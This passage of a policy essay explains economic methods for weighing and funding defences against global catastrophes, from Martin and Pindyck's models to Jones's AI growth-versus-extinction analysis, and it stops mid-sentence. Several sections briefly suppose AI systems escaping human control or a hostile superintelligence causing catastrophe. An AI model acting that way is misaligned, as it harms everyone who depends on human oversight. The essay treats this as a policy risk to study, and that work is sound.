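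Present spending is far too low for this to matter. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost only about 0.3% of average American consumption. Even if its costs and benefits were permanent and the benefits were twenty times the costs, the hurdle for the next measure would rise only from 1 to about 1.06 at n = 2. A finance ministry can safely judge such a package by the ordinary test.

### Martin and Pindyck's seven catastrophes

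Martin and Pindyck illustrate the method by applying it to seven catastrophes, using what they call "rough numbers". The last two columns give society's willingness to pay and whether the catastrophe belongs in the best set.

| Catastrophe | Average interval | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting it | n = 2 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 50 years | 17% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
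| Climate catastrophe | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, accept | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, accept |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, accept |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, accept | 2.0%, accept |

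All seven catastrophes pass the ordinary test at both levels of risk aversion, but the government should avert only five of them at n = 2 and four at n = 4. Climate change is added at n = 4 because it is rare but severe, and higher risk aversion gives severe losses much more weight. Bioterrorism, which is more frequent but less harmful, is dropped.

The gain from choosing the right set is modest here. At n = 2, averting the best five catastrophes is worth about as much as a 28% rise in consumption, and averting all seven about 27%. Officials who used the ordinary test would lose roughly 1% of consumption, which is a lot of money but far less than they would lose by doing nothing.

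Several of the inputs are little more than guesses. The interval for nuclear terrorism comes from averaging two estimates of its annual chance, 7% and 0.5%. The cost of averting a pandemic is a "best guess", because Martin and Pindyck knew of no published estimates. They got the climate cost by doubling the midpoint of a range of 1–3% of GDP, but doubling other values in that range could give anything from 2% to 6%. At n = 2, averting a climate catastrophe would belong in the best set if it cost less than about 3.3%. The example therefore demonstrates the method well but doesn't justify ignoring climate change. It also leaves out nuclear war, asteroid impacts and AI.

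### Catastrophes that kill people

The 2015 model measures all harm as lost consumption, so Martin and Pindyck treated a pandemic that killed 3.5% of people as equivalent to a 17.5% fall in everyone's consumption. Their later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), models deaths directly. It covers economic slumps, which make everyone poorer, and pandemics, which kill people at random but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged.

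They set the value of a statistical life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption. With n = 2, a death then counts as much as a permanent 88% cut in that person's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of people is as bad as a permanent 26% cut in everyone's consumption.

If a pandemic happens once every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of people, society would give up around 10% of its consumption to end pandemics for good (at n = 3). About 40% of that amount comes from the background threat of slumps. The threat of pandemics likewise makes people willing to pay more to prevent slumps. Preventing both is still worth less than the sum of the values of preventing each separately.

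The 2015 scoring rule no longer works once deaths enter the model directly. Deaths split the population into two groups with different levels of consumption in the model, so the Bs can't simply be added together. A government must instead calculate welfare after costs for every combination of measures. Two dangers give only four combinations, but the paper offers no shortcut for a longer list.

The 10% figure also depends heavily on the value of a life, and Martin and Pindyck accept that theirs overstates what society would pay when large numbers of people could die. But even if a life is valued at only two or three times lifetime consumption, Americans would give up 4–9% of consumption, or $0.5–1.3 trillion a year in 2018. The whole budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that year was about $8 billion. These sums are the most that society would pay, not recommended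 budgets, but they exceed the CDC's budget by so much that the case for spending more on pandemics doesn't depend on the exact value of a life.

### Extinction risks reinforce each other

In these models, some people always survive, and they value protection more when other dangers remain. A remaining danger of extinction makes protection less valuable, because there may be nobody left to benefit.

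Suppose humanity faces two independent extinction risks, r₁ and r₂, each 1% a year, and a government discounts future years at d = 1%. The expected number of years of survival, after discounting, is:

1 / (d + r₁ + r₂) = 1 / 0.03 ≈ 33

Removing one risk raises this figure from about 33 years to 1/0.02 = 50 years, a gain of 17. Removing the same risk after the other has gone raises it from 50 to 100 years, a gain of 50. Economists call such measures complements because each makes the other more valuable.

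A government that judges complements one at a time can wrongly reject them all. Suppose that removing each risk costs 35% of the value of every year, as in the first example. The total value, in years at today's standard of living, is then:

Remove neither: 33.3

Remove one: 50 × 0.65 = 32.5

Remove both: 100 × 0.65² = 42.3

In Martin and Pindyck's two-catastrophe example, each measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but the government should take only one. In other cases, neither measure is worth its cost alone, but the two together are.

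The effect is strong in this example because each risk is as large as the discount rate. With a discount rate d and two equal annual risks r, removing one risk is worth (d + 2r)/d times as much once the other has gone, which here is three times as much. If each risk were 0.1% a year and the discount rate were 3%, removing one would be worth only 7% more once the other had gone.

The effect is also small for people alive today. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the chance of a global catastrophe is about 1.85% per decade. Even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, someone with 40 years left would lose, on average, less than 4% of those years. Complementarity therefore matters mainly to governments that give a lot of weight to the distant future.

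### Thorstad's argument

The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same feature of extinction risk against the claim that reducing it has astronomical value. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r on average, counting this century and all later ones. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the value of the cut is:

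f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, because the level of risk cancels out. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05 of a century if the risk starts at 20%, but 0.5 of a century if it starts at 2%. People who think extinction is likely therefore have less reason to expect a vast benefit from preventing it now, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

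Thorstad tests several ways round this result. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing the risk is worth more, but high risk then lowers the benefit even more. Making the reduction permanent doesn't help much either. With a risk of 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

The claim could still hold if we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall permanently. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. The same cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

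Thorstad doubts that such a fall is coming. Some writers expect humanity to grow wiser, but they don't explain how that would cut the risk many times over. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend enough on safety to push the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption, rather than technology, as the source of the danger, and assumes that societies spend optimally. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but do much less against engineered pandemics or hostile AI. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

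*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the long-run risk is very uncertain and may be much lower than he assumes. This matters a great deal. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 10% chance that it then falls to 0.1% and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Surviving this century is then worth:

0.1 × 1,000v + 0.9 × 5v = 104.5v

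Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 2.1 centuries. That is roughly twenty times what the cut would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20% in later centuries. Thorstad's arguments give good reason to doubt that the risk will fall, but his conclusion holds only if it is almost certain not to.

A finance ministry that counts only people alive today can largely ignore this dispute. Thorstad accepts that his argument does little to weaken the case for measures whose benefits to living people already justify their cost, and Shulman and Thornley defend most of their package on that basis. The dispute matters more for refuges.

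### Which result applies when

| Situation | How averting one catastrophe affects the value of averting another | How to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Economic catastrophes that are expensive to avert | Lowers it | Compare whole sets, because some measures that pass alone should be dropped |
| A few cheap measures | Hardly changes it | Use the ordinary test |
| A mixture of pandemics and slumps | Lowers it | Calculate welfare for every combination |
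| Extinction risks that are large compared with the discount rate | Raises it | Compare whole sets, because measures that fail alone may pass together |
| Extinction risks that are small compared with the discount rate | Hardly changes it | Use the ordinary test unless the measures are expensive |

These results assume that the catastrophes are independent. But a pandemic might make a war more likely, and preventing the pandemic would then have an extra benefit that the scoring rule leaves out. A measure can also avert more than one catastrophe, in which case Martin and Pindyck treat those catastrophes as one. If a single payment of 12% of consumption averted two of the seven identical catastrophes, the government should still avert four, but this would cost 32% instead of 40%.

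The examples also assume that a government can avert a catastrophe completely, which it rarely can. This assumption matters less, because in Martin and Pindyck's model halving the chance of a catastrophe gives half of B, and the hurdle still rises as the government does more. Society would pay 11% of consumption to halve a danger that it would pay 20% to remove, so removing the first half is worth more than removing the second. Dividing a fixed budget among partial reductions is a separate problem.

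The assumptions about cost matter most. If costs added up instead of multiplying, so that averting two catastrophes took 24% of consumption instead of 23%, the government should avert only two of the seven identical catastrophes, not four. If both costs and benefits changed the rate of economic growth instead of the level of consumption, the ordinary test would be right for every catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck mention this in a footnote and defend their version as more conventional and reasonable. Their version is reasonable for a permanent programme of inspections or vaccine production, which takes a share of income each year, but it is less clearly right for restrictions on a technology such as AI, because their main cost might be slower growth.

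## Dividing a budget across risks

The first pounds a government spends on reducing a risk usually achieve more than later ones. To reduce expected loss as much as possible with a fixed budget, the government should divide the money so that the last pound spent on each funded risk reduces expected loss by the same amount. If the last pound spent on pandemics reduced expected loss more than the last pound spent on asteroids, moving a pound from asteroids to pandemics would help. A risk should get nothing if even the first pound spent on it would achieve less than the last pound spent elsewhere.

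### A worked example

Suppose a ministry has 10 units of money for three risks, and that spending x on a risk removes this much expected loss:

R × (1 − e^(−x/c))

R is the expected loss if the ministry does nothing, and c measures how expensive the risk is to reduce. Spending c removes about 63% of the loss, and spending another c removes about 63% of what is left. When the ministry has spent x, the marginal return is (R/c) × e^(−x/c), which starts at R/c and falls as x grows.

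| Risk | R | c | Marginal return at the start | Best spending | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 10 | 7.2 | 51 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 20 | 2.8 | 30 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first 1.4 units go to B, although A is two and a half times as large, because money spent on B initially achieves twice as much. By then B's marginal return has fallen to 10, the same as A's. The ministry then gives five-sixths of each further unit to A and one-sixth to B, which keeps the two returns equal. When the money runs out, both returns are about 4.9. C's marginal return is never above 1, so C would receive money only if the budget exceeded about 29 units.

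This is the best plan, and it removes 81 units of loss. Giving everything to A, the largest risk, removes only 63, and so does an equal three-way split. But dividing the money in proportion to the size of each risk removes 80.

A ministry doesn't have to get the split exactly right. Marginal returns are nearly equal near the best split, so moving a little money between risks changes little. But the proportional rule did well here only because spending was effective at reducing the largest risk. Suppose A were ten times as large and a hundred times as expensive to reduce, with R and c both 1,000. The proportional rule would give A 9.6 of the 10 units and remove 17 units of loss, while the best plan would give B about 6 units and remove 42 units of loss.

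Real programmes also come in indivisible units, such as a space telescope. Baum and Barrett compare the task to packing a knapsack, in which one large item may leave no room for two smaller ones that are worth more together. Suppose the budget is 10, one project costs 6 and removes 30 units of loss, and two others cost 5 each and remove 22 each. The first project removes the most loss per unit of money, but funding it leaves only 4, which is too little for either of the others. Funding those two instead would remove 44 units.

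### How this differs from an investor's portfolio

A ministry that minimises expected loss does not have an investor's reason to spread its money. An investor buys many different shares to reduce the variance of the total return, and may accept a lower average return in exchange. If each pound spent on a given risk removed the same amount of loss, however much had already been spent on it, the ministry should put its whole budget into the risk with the highest return.

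The main reason to spread a budget across risks is that each extra dollar spent on the same risk achieves less. Uncertainty about the estimates strengthens the case, because with diminishing returns a mixed plan loses little whichever estimate turns out to be right.

Small programmes also preserve the option to expand quickly. The best plan in the example gives C nothing. But if a few scientists already working on C could build a full programme within a year, while a government starting from nothing would need ten, keeping them employed has a value that the formula leaves out. The mRNA vaccine projects that the US health department began to wind down in 2025 provided an option of this kind.

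### Measures that help against several risks

An all-hazards measure lowers the harm from several risks at once, so its marginal return is the sum of its returns against each one. In the example, the last unit spent on A or B removes about 4.9 units of loss. Suppose the first unit spent on a food reserve would remove 3 units of loss from A and 2.5 from B. An official responsible for only one of the two risks would reject the reserve, but its total reduction of 5.5 units is more than 4.9, so it should get some of the money.

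In Britain, each risk has a lead department, which gains nothing when its spending also reduces risks led by other departments. Departments can therefore easily undervalue measures that reduce several risks at once. A central fund for such measures would help.

In a 2023 report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, former Australian government official Rumtin Sepasspour set out what an all-hazards approach to global catastrophes might include. GCRI's summary of the report, *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes two kinds of policy. Overarching policies manage the whole set of risks, for example through a single assessment or warning system. Cross-cutting policies concern a field, such as health, infrastructure or foreign relations, that affects or is affected by several of the risks.

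Shared measures are also useful when estimates are poor because, as Baum and Barrett point out, it matters less which of two risks is larger if one action reduces both. Their examples include spare capacity in supply chains, since many disasters would close factories and stop ships. Protecting electrical equipment against power surges helps only with solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Stockpiles and spare factories would not help in a disaster that kills everyone at the start, which they think a hostile superintelligence might cause.

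### Layers of defence

Money also has to be divided between the stages of a single catastrophe. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg start from the fact that a catastrophe causes extinction only if prevention, response and resilience all fail:

P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(nobody survives, if it becomes global)

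Suppose extinction requires three layers of defence to fail, and their chances of failure are 10%, 20% and 5%. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 0.1% chance of extinction. Halving any one of them halves the total risk, so a ministry should look for the layer where a halving costs least, which may not be the layer most likely to fail. A cut of one percentage point reduces the total risk most in the layer least likely to fail. Going from 5% to 4% removes a fifth of the total risk, while going from 20% to 19% removes only a twentieth.

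The three researchers conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. Multiplying the layers' chances of failure doesn't by itself justify this. If every $1 billion halved the chance of failure in whichever layer received it, $3 billion would cut the total risk to an eighth however the government divided it. Spreading the money is better only if the second halving in a layer costs more than the first, which is likely because governments tend to do the easy things first.

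The layers can also weaken together. A war that destroyed hospitals and food transport would damage both response and resilience, making a pandemic much more dangerous even if it didn't make one more likely. Preventing such a war would therefore save lives directly and also improve two terms of the formula for pandemics.

### Paying to find out

Before it divides the money, a ministry can pay for research on how to divide it. Suppose it can fund one of two programmes, each costing $1 billion. The first would save 1,000 lives. The second has a 30% chance of saving 3,000 and a 70% chance of saving nobody, an average of 900. Without research, the ministry should choose the first. A perfect study would let it choose the second whenever that one worked:

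0.3 × 3,000 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 1,600 lives

The study is therefore worth 600 lives. A study that gave the right answer only 80% of the time would be worth about 340 lives. At the first programme's cost of $1 million per life, the ministry should pay up to about $340 million for that less reliable study. But if the second programme could save at most 900 people, no study of it would change the decision, so a study would have no value to the ministry.

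Anthony Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied this idea to two real measures. One is to track and deflect asteroids for 30 years, at a cost of $7.5 billion. The other is to store a year's food for 7 billion people, which would cost $1.8 trillion if each person's food cost what the world's poorest people spend on it. Barrett assumed each measure would cut the risks it affects by between 10% and 90%. The asteroid programme works only against objects that telescopes can easily see, while the food would also help after a nuclear war or the impact of a dark comet.

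| | Cut in the annual chance of catastrophe per $1 billion: asteroid programme | Cut per $1 billion: food | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war included | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 10 million | $2 billion |
| Nuclear war left out | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 500 million | $400 million |

An analyst who considered only impacts from space would favour the asteroid programme over food by a factor of about 20. Including nuclear war makes food the better buy, but with less certainty. Food was the better buy in about 80% of the simulations that included nuclear war, while the asteroid programme was better in 99.9% of those that left it out. Research is worth more when the decision is uncertain. The $400 million is probably an overestimate, because Barrett's formula can also give research a positive value when the choice stays the same, which the ordinary definition used above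 does not.

The inputs are only illustrative, and the two measures make an odd comparison because food storage costs 240 times as much as the asteroid programme. A ministry with $10 billion can't afford food storage, and for one that could, the asteroid programme would add little to the cost. Barrett ignored budget limits to keep the calculation simple. The advice on procedure is more useful than the figures. An analyst should start with a rough model of all the major risks, then add detail where better information would be worth most.

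### When a measure makes another risk worse

A measure can lower one risk and raise another, so a ministry has to subtract the increase before comparing the measure's return with others. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a government able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Finding asteroids carries much less of this danger. Astronomers have since ruled out most large impacts for the next century, so even a very small chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit of keeping a powerful deflection system permanently ready.

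Poor risk estimates do more damage when a measure lowers one risk but raises another than they do with all-hazards measures. A government that misjudges the size of a risk can over- or undervalue a food reserve, but the reserve still helps. When a measure involves a trade-off between risks, the same error can make it look beneficial even though it does net harm.

Baum and Barrett give the example of a superintelligent AI that might cause a catastrophe itself or, if it were safe, might prevent others. Suppose that without it the chance of some other global catastrophe this century is 10%, and that a safe superintelligence would cut this to 2%. Launching it lowers the total risk only if its own chance q of causing a catastrophe satisfies:

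q + (1 − q) × 2% < 10%

That requires q to be below about 8%. Someone who thinks the other risks add up to only 3% would need q below about 1%. People who agree on how dangerous the AI is can therefore disagree about whether to launch it. The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. If ten more years of safety research would cut q from 5% to 2%, and the other risks came to about 1% over that time, waiting would be safer than launching now.

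### Fairness between groups

Minimising the total loss doesn't determine who gets the protection. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner who must protect three buildings from an earthquake. The planner can make two of them safe and leave the third to collapse, or give each a two-thirds chance of surviving. On average, one building collapses under either plan.

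The second plan is fairer, but its outcome is less certain. Exactly one building collapses under the first plan, while anywhere from none to three could collapse under the second, depending on how the failures are linked. The chance that all three collapse is about 4% if the failures are independent, and one in three if the buildings always stand or fall together.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that a fairer plan makes the total loss riskier when failures are independent. Blanchet and colleagues extend the result to planners who don't know how the failures are linked, for whom a fairer plan always makes the total more uncertain. Planners for global catastrophes usually don't know how failures are linked. For example, nobody knows whether a disease that overwhelmed one country would overwhelm the rest.

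The conflict between fairness and efficiency matters most if the worst outcome is the loss of everyone. If the three buildings held the last people on Earth, the unfair plan would guarantee that some survived, which is the reasoning behind refuges. For ordinary protection the conflict is often weaker, because the result depends on each extra unit of protection helping a group at least as much as the one before. If the first vaccines and hospital beds in a district save the most lives, an even division is fairer and also saves more people on average.

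### Plans that do tolerably in many futures

All these calculations need probabilities, and experts may disagree too much to supply them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts use computers to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, change it to cope with them, and test it again. They prefer a plan that does reasonably well in most futures to one that is best in the most likely future and poor in the others. American officials used the method in a 2012 study of water shortages in the Colorado River basin.

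Suppose the ministry in the three-risk example doesn't know whether A's expected loss is 100 or only 10. The plans below list the spending on A, B and C.

| Plan | Loss removed if A is 100 | Loss removed if A is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 63 | 6 |
| 7.2, 2.8, 0 (best if A is 100) | 81 | 35 |
| 6, 4, 0 | 80 | 39 |
| 2.4, 6.5, 1.2 (best if A is 10) | 60 | 42 |

The third plan comes within 3 units of the best plan in both futures, though it is the best in neither. Robust plans aren't always this easy to find, particularly when the options are all or nothing, such as allowing or banning a technology. The method also protects only against futures that somebody has thought to include.

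### Iowa's 52 projects

*Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) describes a budget allocation model for American homeland security officials and applies it to Iowa. The model covers 16 hazards, including floods, cyber attacks and pandemics, and 52 projects from the state's emergency plan. Each project multiplies the chance of a hazard, its harm, or both by a factor below 1. For example, a project that the state graded A and that reduces both usually multiplies the chance by 0.9 and the harm by 0.8, which cuts the hazard's expected loss by 28%. When several projects address the same hazard, their factors multiply together. A computer then finds the set of projects that minimises total expected loss within the budget.

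| Budget | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|
| $0 | $7.62 billion |
| $1 million | $5.0 billion |
| $2 million | $4.6 billion |
| $5 million | $4.54 billion |
| $10 million | $4.50 billion |
| $60 million | $4.46 billion |

Returns diminish quickly. The first $900,000 reduces the loss by about $2,900 per dollar. Between $5 million and $10 million, an extra dollar reduces the loss by $8, and beyond $30 million by less than a dollar. Akbari and MacKenzie conclude that Iowa shouldn't spend more than $30 million. Since the hazards' probabilities are annual, spending more might still be worthwhile on a project that lasts many years.

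A larger budget can remove projects from the model's best plan as well as add them. The best plan for $600,000 includes a cheap scheme that encourages towns to join a flood programme, but the best plan for $700,000 replaces that scheme with flood advice and warning sirens. A $24,000 project to protect sewage pumping stations from floods is in the best plan at every budget.

The very high early returns are much less certain than they look. Pandemics account for about $6.7 billion of the $7.62 billion, and all other hazards together account for only $903 million. The first $1 million removes $2.6 billion, so most of that reduction must come from pandemics. Yet the only projects the model applies to pandemics are four general ones: software to help local governments reduce hazards, awareness campaigns, tools that explain protective measures, and training on how to get help with such measures.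 Akbari and MacKenzie assumed that general projects reduce harm half as effectively as targeted ones, but they had no measurements showing that these four would reduce pandemic deaths at all. Their conclusion that projects against many hazards give the best return depends heavily on this assumption.

They acknowledge that they chose "arbitrarily" how to convert the state's grades into percentages. When they tried three other conversions, most of the projects stayed in the plan. They also tried harsher damage estimates, which favoured projects that cover more hazards. These tests are valuable, but they left out the result's weakest point, the assumptions about which hazards each project helps with.

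### The National Risk Index

The National Risk Index, run by the federal disaster agency FEMA, rates every American county's risk from 18 natural hazards, but it doesn't compare ways of reducing those risks. It also doesn't cover pandemics, nuclear war or AI. It is separate from the National Risk Register that Trump ordered in 2025. The index combines the average yearly loss in dollars with how vulnerable a community's people are and how well the community can recover. The last two factors partly correct an unfairness, because a rating based on dollars alone would favour places with expensive buildings.

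The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the index in September 2026. Its report, *Disaster Risk* (2026), found that FEMA had drawn on a wide range of experts and checked its calculations, but had not worked out what officials would need in order to use the results. Some state officials said the index was of minimal value to their planning and that they weren't sure where it fitted in. This is understandable, since a county's score, like a risk matrix, gives no information about measures or their costs.

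GAO also found that FEMA didn't consistently run sensitivity analyses, which test how much a result changes when the inputs change. In late 2025, FEMA replaced its social vulnerability data with a Census Bureau product that its own expert group had judged unsuitable. Officials said the new source better fitted the administration's priorities. More than half of counties received a different vulnerability value, but FEMA didn't check how the change affected their overall risk scores.

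The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, agreed to explain the index better and collect users' opinions by the end of 2027. It rejected the recommendation on sensitivity analysis, arguing that it had already done one and planned no further updates. The second reason is weak, because if the index won't change, users have even more need to know how much the scores depend on the choice of data.

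### Invented numbers

The strongest objection to all these methods is that they turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. A minister who hears that a project saves $2,900 per dollar spent is unlikely to ask where the number came from. Once a model has ranked the options, officials may also stop considering what the model left out, and an agency can use the ranking to defend a choice it has already made.

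But a budget always implies a judgement about returns, even if it is unwritten. A government that spends heavily on one risk and nothing on another acts as if a pound moved to the neglected risk would achieve less. Written figures at least let outsiders find the mistakes. Akbari and MacKenzie published their inputs, so anyone can see that Iowa's early gains depend on how well training and awareness campaigns work in a pandemic. Most of the benefit can also survive a large error. In the three-risk example, a ministry that overestimated A tenfold would still remove 35 of a possible 42 units of loss.

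This defence works only if somebody tests the figures. Departments should publish their inputs and show which plausible changes to them would alter the plan. If a small change in a guess would reverse the choice, departments should say that the figures are too uncertain to decide it. They should then pay for better evidence, choose a mixed plan or let ministers decide openly on other grounds.

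## Advanced AI among the risks a government must weigh

A ministry that divides its budget across risks has to decide where AI belongs on its list. AI could cause a catastrophe itself, for instance if people lost control of it. It could also increase two risks already on the list, nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

### One risk or a cause of others

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed AI in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, RAND's review for the Department of Homeland Security. They expect AI to amplify the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They also think AI itself could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people without control over their own future. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because there is little data or rigorous modelling. AI is the only risk they studied for which they can't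 say with any confidence how much the risk will change in the next decade.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank founded by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, held workshops on the subject with more than 300 people. The final report, Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), uses a formula common in national security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

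AI can raise all three factors by giving attackers new abilities, adding opaque software to systems that people depend on, and leaving less time to correct mistakes. If it raised each factor by 20%, the risk would rise by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). FAS warns against taking the formula literally because the factors aren't independent. For example, attackers adapt to defences. FAS cites several critics, including Louis Anthony Cox, who also showed how risk matrices mislead.

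In a nuclear crisis, an AI system that misread early-warning data could influence a decision to raise the alert or to fire. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government will let a machine make the launch decision, but that AI makes people more likely to start a war, partly through arms races and miscalculation. In biology, a system that helps a scientist analyse data may also help someone else carry out a dangerous experiment.

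A government that treats AI as both a risk and a cause of other risks can easily count the same disaster twice. The table gives hypothetical chances, in percentage points, of three catastrophes this century.

| | Without AI | Added by AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Loss of control over AI | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 9 |

An official can sort these risks by event (4 for nuclear war, 3 for pandemics and 2 for other AI catastrophes) or by cause (5 without AI and 4 with it). Both total 9 points, ignoring the small chance that two of them happen. Listing 4 for nuclear war, 3 for pandemics and 4 for AI gives 11, because it counts AI's contribution to the first two risks twice.

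Published estimates make it easy to count the same risk twice. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) has a separate entry for AI in military decisions, where the most serious long-term danger is AI in nuclear command systems. Anyone who added that entry's risk to an estimate for nuclear war would count some of the same wars twice. According to Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones names two worst cases for AI, and the first is an AI-engineered virus, which a health department would count as a pandemic risk.

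Officials can also double-count the benefits of their measures. Suppose that better respirators would halve the pandemic risk in the table, from 3 points to 1.5, and that AI safeguards would remove the 1 point of the original risk that AI adds. Together they would cut the risk by 2 points, from 3 to 1. Adding their separate reductions would give 2.5 points, because it would count twice the half point of AI risk that either measure would remove.

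A ministry needs the list of risks by event to plan its response and the list by cause to plan prevention, but it should add up the risks in only one of them.

### What sets AI apart

Many governments promote AI, unlike pandemics or asteroid impacts. American policy, in Trump's words quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". States also build nuclear weapons and fund research on dangerous viruses, so AI is not unique in this. But private companies develop most advanced AI, and the ministries that want its economic benefits have good reason to play down its risks.

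The danger from AI could also change a great deal within one budget period, which for British government departments is usually about three years. The chance of a supervolcano eruption will hardly change in that time, whereas forecasters have already badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) therefore recommends tracking a few indicators, such as how much AI research the systems do themselves, and tying each one to a decision so that the indicators don't become "dashboard theater". For example, a ministry could agree in advance that a certain test result would release money from a reserve.

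The same systems can strengthen defences. If a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a bank's software and the bank gets it three months before criminals do, its engineers might repair 900 of them. This is why FAS advises giving defenders early access while restricting everyone else's. Early access helps much more with software than with biology, because a company can send out a software repair in hours but nobody can strengthen people's immune systems that quickly.

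Finally, delaying AI has benefits, unlike delaying the prevention of nuclear war, but a year's delay might also postpone new medicines and higher incomes.

### Growth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the next year, asks how much extinction risk these benefits could justify. In the simplest version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings an annual chance of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as:

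value of a year of life < growth rate / annual risk

A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or roughly six years of consumption. If the annual risk is 1%, the figure to compare with this is 10, which is higher, so society should go ahead with advanced AI. At a 2% risk the figure falls to 5, which is below six, so society should never start.

How long to continue depends on risk aversion, which is n in Martin and Pindyck's model. As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when that relative value reaches 10. At n = 1 that takes 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high, with about a one in three chance of extinction along the way. At n = 2 it takes 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

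Jones chose the 1% and 2% risks only for illustration. A second version instead calculates the largest one-off extinction risk that society should accept. The middle column assumes an economic "singularity", in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. The last column assumes 10% growth and medical advances that halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

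| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

It may seem odd that infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1% at n = 2. On Jones's scale, a year of life is worth 6 at today's consumption and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would already raise the average to 6.5, after discounting. Society should therefore accept a risk of at most:

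1 − 6.5/7 = 7.1%

Longer lives make a much larger difference because their benefit has no such ceiling. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the infinite-consumption case at n = 2, a lower discount rate cuts that risk to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same but raises it to 91% if they double. A government could therefore use this model to defend almost any policy by choosing its assumptions about medicine and future generations.

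The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. A more practical gap is the lack of an option to wait while researchers make AI safer. A forum post with a similar title, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds pauses to the model. Its author found a coding error in 2025, and in the corrected version pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

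Jones's equations also allow a rough estimate of how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. In the infinite-consumption case at n = 2, if launching AI today carries a 5% risk of extinction, a five-year wait is worthwhile if it cuts that risk below about 4.1%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the wait has to cut the risk below about 1.8%, because some people who could have lived much longer with AI would die during the wait. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on how much safer it would make AI.

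### How much to spend on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that society will build advanced AI and asks how much it should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

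The main calculation assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. It gives no weight to future generations. Jones concludes that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

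That result fails a simple check. For each American, the cost and benefit would be about:

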